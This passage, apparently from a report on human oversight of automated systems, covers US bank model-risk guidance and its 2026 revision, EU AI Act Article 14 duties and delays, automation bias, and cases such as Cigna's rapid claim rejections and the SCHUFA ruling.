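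US regulators also told banks to have people challenge their models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk centered on *effective challenge*. The guidance defined this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The challengers needed an incentive to find faults, the competence to do so, and enough influence that others had to act on what they found.

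The guidance was already in force in January 2012, when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty VaR model under pressure from colleagues. The reviewers may have been competent, but they had little incentive to find faults. The case shows that the three conditions were well chosen, but that including them in guidance did not ensure they were met.

The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, along with related documents on credit scoring and money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as risk-based, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version appears to keep the idea of challenge, since a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory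 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "effective independent challenge" among its main points.

The consequences of ignoring the guidance have changed more. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. One argument for this approach is that under a uniform standard, a bank may spend as much effort documenting a harmless model as examining a dangerous one. But someone who challenges a model inside a bank has less influence if a colleague can reply that the regulator won't object. Supervisors can still act against unsafe banking in general, but they usually get the evidence only when the losses occur.

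The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The OCC's reason, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise credit files must therefore decide for itself how to challenge the result, even though a summary is harder to backtest than a VaR figure.

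### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further and makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems. These include programs that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

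- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

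The second item on the list names a term from psychology, but awareness is a weak remedy. A briefing on automation bias reduced only one of two kinds of error among students and had no measurable effect on airline crews. The last two items are stronger because they give people the power to act rather than just awareness, though they help only someone who has already noticed that something is wrong.

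Article 14 also covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checking matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side with the same aid, did no better than people working alone. Two officers who each compare the photographs without knowing the other's answer might do better, but both would begin from the same suggested match.

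These duties have not yet been tested in practice. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

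### The overseer who takes the blame

Some critics think such rules can make matters worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Air France 447, where much of the early discussion focused on the pilots. The Tempe crash fits her description better, since prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

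Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies depend on people telling correct advice from incorrect advice, which experiments show they do poorly. The policies then do harm by making a flawed algorithm appear supervised, which lets an agency answer any complaint by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

Lack of time can make even an expert's oversight meaningless. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At two minutes each, the work would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna disputed the account and said that the program sped up payment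 for routine procedures. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures are no evidence that they checked the claims.

Human oversight has worked in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a US telephone hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff used a program's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and they knew the work. The Cigna doctors may have had as much expertise, but they had no time to use it.

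Another reply is that the law can look past the formal decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. The EU's restrictions on automated decisions therefore still apply when a bank clerk signs whatever the score implies. Courts also do not always blame only the person nearest the controls. The Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus, and the Miami jury made Tesla pay for part of a crash that the driver had largely caused.

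These replies answer the objection about blame better than the one about ability. A company that pays its share of the damages has an incentive to give its overseers time and authority, but someone still has to check whether they catch errors. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its overseers do so before using human oversight to justify an algorithm. The agency could mix 100 known errors into ordinary work and count how many the overseers find. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch.
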